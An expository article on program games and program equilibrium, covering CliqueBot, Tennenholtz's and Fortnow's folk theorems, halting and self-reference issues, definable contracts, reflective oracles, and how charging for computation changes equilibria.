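# Program games: the modeling choices and what program equilibrium assumes

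## What a program game is and what its definition leaves open

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other programs' source code as input, and its output becomes its player's move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. Game theorists use program games to model parties that can inspect each other's decision procedures. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions as examples. Much of the interest in program games comes from the result that players who submit programs can cooperate in equilibrium in games where players who choose moves directly cannot.

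### The base game

Every program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. In normal form, the base game consists of a list of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a utility function that assigns the player a payoff for every combination of actions. The players act simultaneously and care only about their own payoffs. A player may choose a single action or use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions, in which case players care about their expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

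The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players and two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D). Both Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

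Each player's payoff in the table is the sum of 1 if that player defects and 3 if the other player cooperates. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 expects (1 − p) + 3q and player 2 expects (1 − q) + 3p. Player 1 controls only p, and lowering it raises player 1's expected payoff whatever q is, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each 3.

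### Submitting programs

Now let player 1 submit a program P₁ and player 2 a program P₂, each from some set of permitted programs. Write P₁(P₂) for the output of P₁ when its input is the text of P₂. Player i's payoff in the program game is

uᵢ(P₁(P₂), P₂(P₁)),

where uᵢ is the utility function of the base game. With more than two players, each program receives the texts of all the others. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. For two players, the pair (P₁, P₂) is a program equilibrium if every permitted alternative Q for player 1 satisfies

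u₁(Q(P₂), P₂(Q)) ≤ u₁(P₁(P₂), P₂(P₁)),

and the matching condition holds for player 2.

The alternative Q occurs twice on the left-hand side because a player who switches to Q changes both their own program and the input to the opponent's program, which may then output a different action. This distinguishes the program game from the base game, where the opponent's action stays fixed when a player deviates. The dominance argument for defection compares C with D against a fixed action of the opponent, so it does not carry over to the choice between programs.

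The base game's equilibria remain equilibria of the program game, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes that players can always submit a constant program, which plays the same action whatever its input. A player facing a constant program can therefore get exactly the payoffs that the base game allows against that action. So two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of 1 each.

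Mutual cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, through a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, which is at least 2 less than before. By symmetry, the same is true for player 2.

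The argument requires only that the programs' outputs count as the players' moves, not repeated play or outside enforcement of a promise to cooperate. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player who submits it never receives the lone cooperator's payoff of 0. Its weakness is that the other program must match it exactly. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that CliqueBot does not cooperate with a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently.

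Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium", but Preston McAfee in 1984, Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 had already described programs that cooperate only with their own copies. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard pictured a tournament in which five copies of such a program and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each player 1. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each self-recognizing program gets 2 from each of its four matches with copies and 1 from each of its five matches with defectors, for a total of 13.

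### Which payoffs an equilibrium can yield

Mutual cooperation is one of many outcomes that programs like CliqueBot can support, and two conditions on payoffs mark out the rest.

A list of payoffs, one per player, is feasible if some combination of strategies in the base game yields it. Cooper and colleagues distinguish between payoffs that are feasible when the players draw their actions independently and those that are feasible when the draws can be correlated. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places, and each has a different favorite. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favorite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. If a coin that both can see picks the place, each gets 1.5 on average, which they cannot both get by drawing independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the two sets of feasible payoffs are the same because payoffs depend only on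 how often each player cooperates.

The other condition concerns what a player can hold on to when everyone else turns hostile. Player 1's minimax value in a two-player game is

v₁ = min over s₂ of [ max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂) ],

where s₂ ranges over player 2's mixed strategies and a₁ over player 1's actions. Player 2 picks the strategy that hurts most, given that player 1 will respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's best response is always to defect, which earns 1 + 3q. Player 2 makes that as small as possible by setting q = 0, so the minimax value is 1. With more players, all the others choose their strategies to hold the one player down. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value.

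If the permitted programs always halt, then by Tennenholtz's folk theorem a list of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible without correlation and individually rational. To support such an outcome, all players submit the same program text. The text lists each player's strategy in the outcome and, for each player, the strategies the others use to hold that player to the minimax value after a deviation. Each program compares the other texts with its own and plays its listed strategy if they all match. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the listed punishment, and the deviator gets at most the minimax value, which is no better than the payoff from going along.

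CliqueBot is the special case with mutual cooperation as the outcome and defection as the punishment. Conversely, no equilibrium of a two-player program game gives a player less than their minimax value, because either player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays a mixed strategy guaranteeing that value (such a strategy exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem). The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds supports the same kind of range of payoffs. In a program game, comparing program texts makes the threat possible within a single round.

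The range is wide. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several of the papers on program equilibrium, gave an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other 100% of the time. By the payoff rule above, the first expects 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 and the second 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The player who always cooperates has no better option, since any other program sets off permanent defection and brings at most 1. The favored player can cooperate as little as a third of the time, at which point the other player expects exactly 1 and loses nothing by switching programs. One player always cooperating while the other always defects cannot be an equilibrium, because the cooperator would get 0, which is below the minimax value.

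### How a program refers to its own text

CliqueBot has to compare the opponent's text with its own, and it is not obvious that a program can do this. A program cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then be longer than itself.

One solution is to build self-reference into the rules. In Tennenholtz's programming language, the expression MY PROGRAM stands for the text of whatever program it occurs in, and Fortnow gives each program its own code as an additional input. But an ordinary language is enough without these additions. Howard wrote a self-recognizing procedure in plain English, consisting of a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The procedure checks that a candidate text begins with the quoted passage and that the remainder is the same passage in quotation marks. Only the procedure's own text passes both checks. The quoted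 passage need not contain another quotation, so the nesting ends after one level.

Howard also gave a version in the programming language BASIC. It has eighteen lines of instructions, then eighteen lines that hold those instructions as data, and a line that marks the end. A program that can reproduce its own text is called a quine, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can be written in any general-purpose programming language. Most authors assume that programs have direct access to their own code, and Oesterheld observes that results about the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same if programs reconstruct it in this way instead.

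### Why two programs that run each other never stop

CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, without checking what the opponent's program would do. A more natural idea is to run the opponent's program. Let M be the program that runs the opponent's program with M's own text as input and outputs the same move. M cooperates against a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects because M's text differs from its own.

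If both players submit M, neither copy ever returns a move. Player 1's copy has to run player 2's copy, which has to start a new run of player 1's, and so on without end. Each run needs the result of the next, so more computing power would not help. The rule "play what the opponent plays" is still consistent, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it.

Howard described this regress in 1988 and concluded that the rules must require an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Fortnow says it is why Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops. The regress depends on both players using the same approach at the same time. As Oesterheld remarks in the interview with Filan, M would work well for a player who submitted first, if the other player then chose a program in reply. M would return the second player's own move, so that player would earn 3 by cooperating and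 1 by defecting.

### What the definition leaves open

When two copies of M meet, the expression uᵢ(P₁(P₂), P₂(P₁)) has no value, so the definition of a program game needs a rule about halting. Duclaux and colleagues require every permitted program to halt on every other. Oesterheld also allows for a default move, such as defection, when a program runs forever. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case and restrict which programs count as possible deviations. These rules define different games, and a pair of programs may be an equilibrium in one but not in another.

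The set of permitted programs depends on the programming language. If the language allows only constant programs, no program can respond to another, so the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. If the language lets programs compare their texts, players can submit CliqueBot.

Definitions also differ in how they handle randomness. Tennenholtz's programs output a probability for each action. Fortnow's are deterministic, but players may choose among them at random. Cooper and colleagues give programs streams of random numbers, which can be private to each program or shared by all. This choice affects which correlated outcomes the programs can produce.

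The definition also assumes that each program receives the other's exact text. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption about real interactions, and also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent may have submitted.

The equilibrium requires players to be bound by their programs' outputs. This commitment is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the formula. Suppose player 1 could overrule CliqueBot's output after player 2's CliqueBot had already cooperated. Player 1 would defect and get 4 instead of 3. Player 2 would reason the same way, and cooperation would break down.

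Even with all of this settled, the folk theorem leaves a continuum of equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including mutual defection. Nash equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect one over another.

Four influential ways of specifying the game differ in how they deal with endless computation. Tennenholtz permits only programs that are guaranteed to halt. Fortnow permits any program but reduces a player's payoff with each step the program takes. Barasz and colleagues have programs search for a proof that the opponent cooperates and defect if there is none. Oesterheld, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), has a program cooperate immediately with some small probability and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result, so a chain of programs running each other ends with probability 1.

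## First view: allow only programs that always halt

Tennenholtz avoided endless computation by choosing a programming language in which every program halts. If all permitted programs halt against one another, every combination of programs has a payoff without a special rule for endless runs. The program game is then an ordinary normal-form game, so standard theorems apply. Duclaux and colleagues, for instance, use John Nash's existence theorem to show that when the set of permitted programs is finite, the program game has at least one equilibrium, though players may have to choose among programs at random.

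The restriction also excludes programs designed to run forever. Cooper and colleagues do not build halting into their definition, so they need extra conditions to rule this out.

The restriction also does not shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs, as long as each player submits a single program and the programs share no random numbers. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, halting programs already support every list of payoffs that is feasible without correlation and individually rational. Equilibrium payoffs would still have to meet both conditions if the language had loops, so adding loops could create new ways to reach these payoffs but no new payoffs.

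### Tennenholtz's language

Tennenholtz defines the language in an appendix by a formal grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text. Programs consist of four kinds of instruction:

- An assignment, such as X(1, 2) := (0.6, 0.4), stores a probability distribution over moves in a variable.
- DO(0.6, 0.4) ends the program, and the computer draws the player's move with those probabilities. DO can also take a variable that holds a distribution.
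- IF condition THEN program ELSE program selects one of two continuations.
- STOP marks the end. It is there only for clarity, since a program stops at DO anyway.

A condition tests whether two items are equal or unequal. The items can be the submitted texts (P1, P2 and so on, or MY PROGRAM), the players' numbers (including MY INDEX, the number of the player who submitted the program), variables or distributions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the probability of cooperation listed first, both players can submit:

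IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP;

This is CliqueBot without any self-reference. With only two players, comparing the two submitted texts is enough.

With more players, the program behind the folk theorem stores the listed strategies in variables and uses MY INDEX to find the right one. For example, if P1 differs from MY PROGRAM, player 2's copy plays X(1, 2), its part in punishing player 1. If all the texts match, it plays X(2, 2), its part in the agreed outcome. The grammar allows any real numbers as probabilities, but Tennenholtz notes that a real computer with k binary digits could represent them only to within 2⁻ᵏ.

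Every program in the language halts because no instruction repeats or jumps back, so each instruction runs at most once. A program can compare the submitted texts but cannot execute them. A referee can make sure that a program yields a move just by checking that every branch leads to a DO and that any variable used there has a value. No such check exists for a general-purpose language, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

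This simplicity means that programs can learn very little about each other. In a two-player game, a program can test only whether the opponent's text equals its own, so it has to treat an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector alike. Tennenholtz considers the exact syntax unimportant, as long as the language has assignment, IF THEN ELSE and comparison.

### Other languages and ill-formed programs

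For any other language, Tennenholtz requires that a program reach a DO action whatever programs the other players submit. Duclaux and colleagues require only that the permitted programs halt on one another, so a program may run forever on any other input.

One program that shows the difference runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the resulting move. If the opponent's text contains an endless loop, this program may never reach a DO. But if players may submit only this program, CliqueBot and the two constant programs, every pairing halts. When the program plays against its own copy, it runs the copy against the cooperator, the copy runs the cooperator, and the program cooperates. So whether a program is safe to allow can depend on which others are allowed.

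Players may still submit texts that break the grammar or fail to determine a move. Tennenholtz treats every such text as a single program called *false*, which the computer does not execute. A player who submits *false* gets a payoff below any in the base game, and each player with a valid program then gets a payoff above any in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, these could be −1 and 5. No player gains by submitting an invalid text, because any valid program yields at least 0. One player's mistake also cannot hurt another player. The equilibria are the same as if the rules banned invalid texts.

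The penalty works only if the computer can recognize an ill-formed program. It can do this in Tennenholtz's language, but in a general-purpose language it would have to detect programs that never halt, which no algorithm can do in every case. The rules would then need another way to set the payoffs when a program never halts.

### Programs as conditions on behavior

Comparing texts is a crude way to respond to an opponent. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) wanted programs to respond to behavior instead. They considered letting a program test whether its opponent computes the same function as it does, but no algorithm can decide this in general. They settled on programs that state conditions on the players' moves.

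In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a program has the form "cooperate if φ, otherwise defect", where φ is a logical statement such as "player 2 cooperates". In longer games, a program is a tree of such choices, and its conditions can refer to past and future moves. Nobody has to run these programs to define the result. An outcome is *coherent* if every player's move agrees with the condition in that player's program. The number of coherent outcomes varies, as these examples from the paper show, with player 1's move listed first:

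| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always cooperates) | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
| both cooperate | at least one player cooperates | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |

So the conditions always have a meaning, but they do not always determine a unique outcome. Turning these programs into a program game would still require a rule for pairs with several coherent outcomes or none. It can be hard even to tell which pairs need the rule. Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but van der Hoek and his coauthors prove that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

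They also prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the players' decisions do not depend on one another in a circle. In a single round with two players, this condition allows at most one program to depend on the other player's move. The result does not cover two programs that each cooperate if the other does, which is the case that makes program games interesting.

The paper also connects coherent outcomes to logic programming, in which a program is a list of rules such as "if player 2 cooperates, then player 1 cooperates". Coherent outcomes correspond exactly to what logicians call supported models, which are sets of facts that obey every rule and include no fact without a rule to back it. Answer set semantics, the dominant reading of such rules in the field, can give a different result. If each program cooperates when the other does, the only solution is one in which neither player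 cooperates or defects, because nothing forces either move. Adding a rule that each player makes exactly one move restores the two coherent outcomes.

### Definable contracts

Economists face the same problem with contracts that refer to other contracts, which Peters and Szentes (2012) study in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*. In an example from their 2009 working paper, two firms each sign a contract to charge strictly less than the other, which is contradictory. If each firm instead promises to charge a high price when the other does and to sell at marginal cost otherwise, two outcomes are consistent with the contracts.

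Peters and Szentes avoid both difficulties by making a contract depend on the texts of the other contracts instead of the other players' actions. They assign each text a unique number, its Gödel code. A contract is then a function from the other contracts' numbers to a move, or to a set of moves from which the player chooses later. The function must be *definable*, meaning that some formula φ(x, y) in the language of arithmetic is true exactly when y is a permitted move for input x. For example, if 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection, the formula "y is 0 or 1, and x + y is even" defines a contract that cooperates when the other contract's number is even and defects when it is odd.

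A contract in this language can refer to itself without a special expression like MY PROGRAM. The construction starts with a template T that has a blank x: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text obtained by writing x into the blank of text number x; otherwise defect." T also has a number, say t. Writing t into T's blank produces a contract that cooperates if the other contract is text number t with t in its blank. Since text number t is T, that text is the contract itself. The contract therefore cooperates only with copies of itself, which makes it CliqueBot in arithmetical form.

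These contracts raise no halting problem because an arithmetical formula is either true or false of given numbers, whether or not anyone can find out which. But no computer could carry out some of them. For example, a contract could prescribe cooperation if the other contract's number is also the number of a Turing machine that halts, and defection otherwise. This contract always determines a move, but no algorithm can work out the move in every case.

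Peters and Szentes chose this larger set because they considered it arbitrary to allow only Turing machines that always halt. The objection has some merit. Any language whose texts a computer can recognize and whose programs all halt leaves out some other program that always halts, so there is no largest such language to choose. One program it leaves out reads a text Q and checks whether Q belongs to the language. If Q does, the program runs Q on Q's own text and outputs the opposite move. Otherwise, it defects. This program always halts, but it cannot belong to the language, because it would then have to output the opposite of its own output when given its own text.

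But Peters and Szentes also want players to be able to work out from the contracts what they have to do, and definable contracts fit poorly with that aim. The contracts in the equilibria they construct are all computable, so the uncomputable ones serve only as possible deviations. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, report that papers by Forges and by Peters in 2013 instead restricted the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress.

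### Why both players cannot fully predict each other

If every program in a language halts, the language can't let both players run any opponent's program in full and act on the result. Matching pennies shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

Suppose there were such a language, so that each program could find out the opponent's move against it. Player 1 could submit Copy, which plays the opponent's move, and player 2 could submit Reverse, which plays the opposite of the opponent's move. Let c be Copy's move against Reverse and r be Reverse's move against Copy. Both moves exist, since all programs halt. Copy's definition requires c = r, but Reverse's requires r ≠ c. This is a contradiction, so there is no such language.

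This failure is deeper than the regress between two copies of M, the program that runs its opponent and copies the move. Two copies of M have consistent outcomes, but running them never reaches one. Copy and Reverse have no consistent outcome, so no method of prediction could find one. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use matching pennies in *Reflective Oracles* to challenge the assumption that ideal reasoners can work out what each of their actions would lead to. They add that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program halts, would not help, because it makes ordinary programs predictable but not other programs that use the oracle.

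Definable contracts have a similar limit, even though they need not be computable. No definable contract can test whether any other contract, however it is worded, describes the same function as "always cooperate", although Peters and Szentes suggest that contracts could make such tests. If one could, it could test the contract "cooperate if S is true, otherwise defect" for any arithmetical statement S. That contract describes the same function as "always cooperate" exactly when S is true, so the test would define truth for all of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that.

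Letting programs output probabilities, as Tennenholtz's do, avoids only the simplest version of the contradiction. If Copy plays heads with its opponent's probability and Reverse plays heads with 1 minus its opponent's probability, both can play heads half the time. The contradiction returns if Reverse instead plays heads for certain when Copy's probability of heads is below 1/2, and tails for certain otherwise. Copy's probability must then be 0 or 1 to match Reverse's, but Reverse plays heads if it is 0 and tails if it is 1, so the two can't match.

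Fallenstein and colleagues get around this with a *reflective oracle*. It tells a program whether another program's probability of a given output is above or below a threshold, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly at the threshold. Copy and Reverse can then both play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. Players who use one to choose their best move, taking the others' moves as fixed, play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct strategies from reflective oracles that are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approximate them ever more closely but cannot tell how close it has come, so it can never halt with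 a guaranteed answer.

### Running an opponent under a time limit

The matching-pennies argument doesn't rule out partial prediction. Player 1's programs can safely run player 2's programs if player 2's programs only compare texts. Both players' programs can also run each other under a time limit. For example, a program can run its opponent for at most 1,000 steps, copy the opponent's move if one appears, and otherwise play a default move. This program always halts, and it copies the move of any opponent that answers within 1,000 steps.

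Two copies of this program, however, never compute each other's moves. One copy would have to run the other to the end and then take at least one more step, so it would need more steps than an identical program with identical input, which is impossible. Both copies therefore reach the limit and play the default.

Neither default works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the default is defection, two copies defect and each player gets 1. If the default is cooperation, two copies cooperate and each player gets 3, but this is not an equilibrium because a player can gain by switching to a program that idles for 1,000 steps and then defects. The time-limited program reaches its limit and cooperates, so the player who switched gets 4 and the other gets 0.

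## Second view: allow any program and charge for running time

Fortnow lets players submit any program in any general-purpose language, but each step a program takes multiplies its player's payoff by a number δ slightly below 1. After t steps, the player keeps δᵗ of the payoff from the base game. A player whose program never returns a move gets nothing. Programs may therefore run one another in full, and it is up to the players not to submit programs that run forever.

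For the computers of 2008, Fortnow suggested a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, a billion steps reduce a player's payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%. The idea comes from the standard assumption in economics that people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. Before the paper, Fortnow argued in the Computational Complexity blog post *Discounted Time* (2008) that a gradual loss is more realistic than a deadline, since nobody is happy with an answer after 60 minutes but miserable if it takes 61. Deadlines are simpler to enforce, however. A tournament of code-reading programs that Filan took part in disqualified any program that ran too long.

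### The payoff rules

Suppose player 1's program returns action a₁ after t steps and player 2's returns a₂ after s steps. Either program may also fail to return a move, by running forever or by giving an output that is not an action of the base game. That makes four cases:

| Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns a₁ | returns a₂ | δᵗ u₁(a₁, a₂) | δˢ u₂(a₁, a₂) |
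| returns a₁ | returns no move | δᵗ × the highest u₁(a₁, b) over player 2's actions b | 0 |
| returns no move | returns a₂ | 0 | δˢ × the highest u₂(b, a₂) over player 1's actions b |
| returns no move | returns no move | 0 | 0 |

If both players use M, the program that runs its opponent and plays the same move, each now gets 0. This is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to an unconditional cooperator gets almost 3.

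Each player's payoff is discounted only for their own program's steps. Fortnow did not want to punish one player because the other's program ran for a long or infinite time. For the same reason, a player whose opponent never moves gets the best payoff their own action allows. Fortnow's results would still hold if the discount depended on the sum or the maximum of the two running times, or if a player whose opponent never moves got the worst payoff instead of the best. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, add that a player who finishes early can use the remaining time for something else.

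The charge does not protect the time-limited program that cooperates by default. A defector can idle past the program's limit of 1,000 steps, and at Fortnow's suggested rate this reduces the defector's payoff by only about a billionth.

### The folk theorem and its equilibrium program

Fortnow's folk theorem uses a different threat point from Tennenholtz's. Let w₁ be the most that player 1 can guarantee with a single action if player 2 sees that action before responding:

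w₁ = max over a₁ of [ min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂) ].

Define w₂ in the same way for player 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both values are 1, because defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees only 0. (The formulas printed in the paper swap the players' utilities, but the proof holds a deviating player to these values.)

The theorem requires that the base game have no negative payoffs and that it have what Fortnow calls a non-empty interior, meaning that each player i has some outcome with a payoff above wᵢ. If a probability distribution over pairs of actions, correlated or not, gives each player i an expected payoff of at least wᵢ, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ below 1 for which the program game has an equilibrium with expected payoffs within ε of those.

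Both players submit programs that work as follows:

1. The program compares the opponent's text with the text it expects, ignoring a random string that each player has written into their own program.
2. If the texts match, the program combines the two random strings to select a pair of actions, and plays its own part.
3. If they do not match, the program runs the opponent's program on the inputs it actually has and waits for its move.
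4. If a move appears, the program plays whichever action hurts the opponent most in combination with that move.

If both players comply, neither program runs the other, so there is no regress. If player 2 instead submits a different program that halts, player 1's program responds to its move with the worst available punishment, and player 2 gets at most w₂. If the different program never halts, player 2 gets 0. A program that tries to run player 1's program in full never halts, because player 1's program would in turn be running it. Player 2 also cannot gain by choosing the random string unfairly, because player 1's string is random.

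The payoffs are only within ε of the target because the programs take time to compare texts, and because there are more probability distributions than programs to produce them. But the equilibrium is exact, so no player can gain by deviating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the harshest punishment whichever move the opponent makes, so a program does not need to run its opponent, and CliqueBot is enough. If CliqueBot takes t steps to compare the texts, each player gets 3δᵗ when both submit it, while a player who deviates gets at most 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as the comparison takes fewer than about 1.1 trillion steps. A player does not benefit from leaving out the comparison to save time, because the opponent's CliqueBot would see a different text and defect.

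The condition about the interior needs a small correction. As written, it can hold even when no single distribution gives both players more than wᵢ. The proof requires such a distribution, so that each player has something to lose by deviating. In some games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the written condition holds but no such distribution exists.

The punishment can also lower the payoff of the player who carries it out. If a deviating program runs for trillions of steps before it returns a move, the player whose program waits for it loses most of their payoff too. This loss doesn't affect whether the programs form a Nash equilibrium, because it doesn't occur while both players comply.

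### A game in which a tiny charge removes an equilibrium

Fortnow uses this game to show why the interior matters:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing U and can never get more than 1, so the interior is empty.

The players can reach the payoffs (1, 3) if player 2 plays R and player 1 plays U two-thirds of the time, which gives player 2 an average of (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3. Both minimax values are 1, so (1, 3) is an equilibrium payoff by Tennenholtz's theorem when computation is free. Player 1 is willing to follow the agreed program because no other program gives player 1 a higher payoff.

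With a charge for time, player 1 is no longer indifferent. A program that plays U at once gets 1 with the smallest discount, while a program that first reads player 2's text gets at most 1 with a larger discount. In equilibrium, player 1's program must therefore move immediately, without checking anything. For player 2 to get about 3, player 1's program must play U at least some of the time. But a program that checks nothing cannot punish player 2 for switching to L, which yields 5 instead of 4 against U and the same as R against D. Once player 2 plays L, player 1 gets nothing from D and always plays U. The payoffs are then near (1, 5), and no equilibrium comes close to (1, 3).

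This happens no matter how close δ is to 1, because a player who is otherwise exactly indifferent will take even a negligible saving.

### A game that gains an equilibrium

In Largest Integer, two players each name an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100 and the other gets 0. If they tie, each gets 50. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever probabilities one player assigns to the integers, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time.

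Fortnow's program game does have an equilibrium. Each player submits a program that outputs 1 if the opponent's program has the expected text. Otherwise, it runs that program and outputs the result plus one. If both players do this, they tie and get slightly less than 50 each. A player who deviates gets 0, because their program either runs forever or outputs a number that the other program beats.

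Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this because they can compare texts but not run them. Such a program's response to an unfamiliar text cannot depend on the number that text will produce, so a deviating player can pick a number large enough to beat almost any such response. The equilibrium is therefore possible because programs can run their opponents and because running forever gives a payoff of 0. The discount on programs that halt only lowers the payoffs slightly.

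Fortnow and Santhanam study the same game with a charge for time, but neither player can access the other's code. As the charge shrinks toward zero, the only payoffs that remain possible are 0 for both players, because each spends so long producing an enormous number that the discount wipes out the prize.

### When thinking costs more than it earns

Charging for time also changes what counts as good play in games that are too hard to solve. Fortnow's example is chess, with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Without the charge, equilibrium requires perfect play. With it, if perfect play requires searching the full tree of moves, a player who searches would end up with less than the 1 they could get by resigning at once. Fortnow suggests, without proving it, that an equilibrium would look more like the way people and computers play, with a limited search followed by an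 estimate of who is ahead.

Fortnow and Santhanam proved a result of this kind for a simpler game. Alice sends Bob an integer, and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since every integer has a factorization and the theory ignores the time needed to find it.

In their version, each step Alice takes multiplies her payoff by 1 − d, and each step Bob takes multiplies his by 1 − dᶜ, where d is small and c is greater than 1. Alice can then take roughly 1/d steps before she loses much of her payoff, and Bob can take roughly 1/dᶜ. If Alice sends a number with n digits, where n is slightly less than 1/d, Bob has time for about nᶜ steps. Whether he should try to factor the number depends on whether factoring is possible in that time.

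Fortnow and Santhanam look for pairs of programs that remain in equilibrium as computers get faster. In a *uniform equilibrium*, the gain from switching to any other fixed program vanishes as d approaches 0. If an efficient algorithm can factor almost all the numbers that Alice could quickly generate, then for large enough c, every uniform equilibrium gives Alice 1 and Bob 2. If factoring is hard on average, a uniform equilibrium with those payoffs still exists, but there is another in which Alice sends a long random number, Bob gives up immediately, and Alice gets 2 and Bob 1. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, would choose the second.

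### When charging for computation leaves no equilibrium

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) allows the charge to depend on almost anything about a program, including its running time, memory, length or use of random numbers. The programs do not read one another's code. In one example, a single player is asked whether a large number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. For a large enough number, the charge for computing the answer is more than the extra dollar, so the player should decline.

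With more than one player, a charge can leave the game with no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Without charges, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose the charge is 1 for a program that always plays the same move and 2 for a program that randomizes. A player who randomizes can switch to the single move that does best against the opponent, which scores at least as well before the charge and reduces the charge by 1. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can switch to a move that beats the other's.

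The problem can arise even without a direct charge for randomness. Halpern and Pass consider a game in which the first 10,000 steps are free and programs randomize by tossing fair coins. A program that always stops within T steps can make at most T tosses, so the probability of each move is a multiple of 1/2ᵀ and can't be exactly 1/3. A program can give each move a probability of exactly 1/3 by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four results to the three moves and starting again on the fourth. But it will sometimes run past the free steps, and a player can avoid that charge by always playing rock.

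Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, can randomize among them without penalty, and have computable payoffs. Fortnow's players can also randomize among deterministic programs without penalty, which avoids the problem in rock-paper-scissors. But they choose from infinitely many programs, so this theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium.

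A fixed limit on computation, like a charge for it, can leave a game without an equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) examines players whose running time can grow no faster than some power of the size of the game. In some infinite games, a player can improve on any strategy by computing a little longer while staying within the limit.

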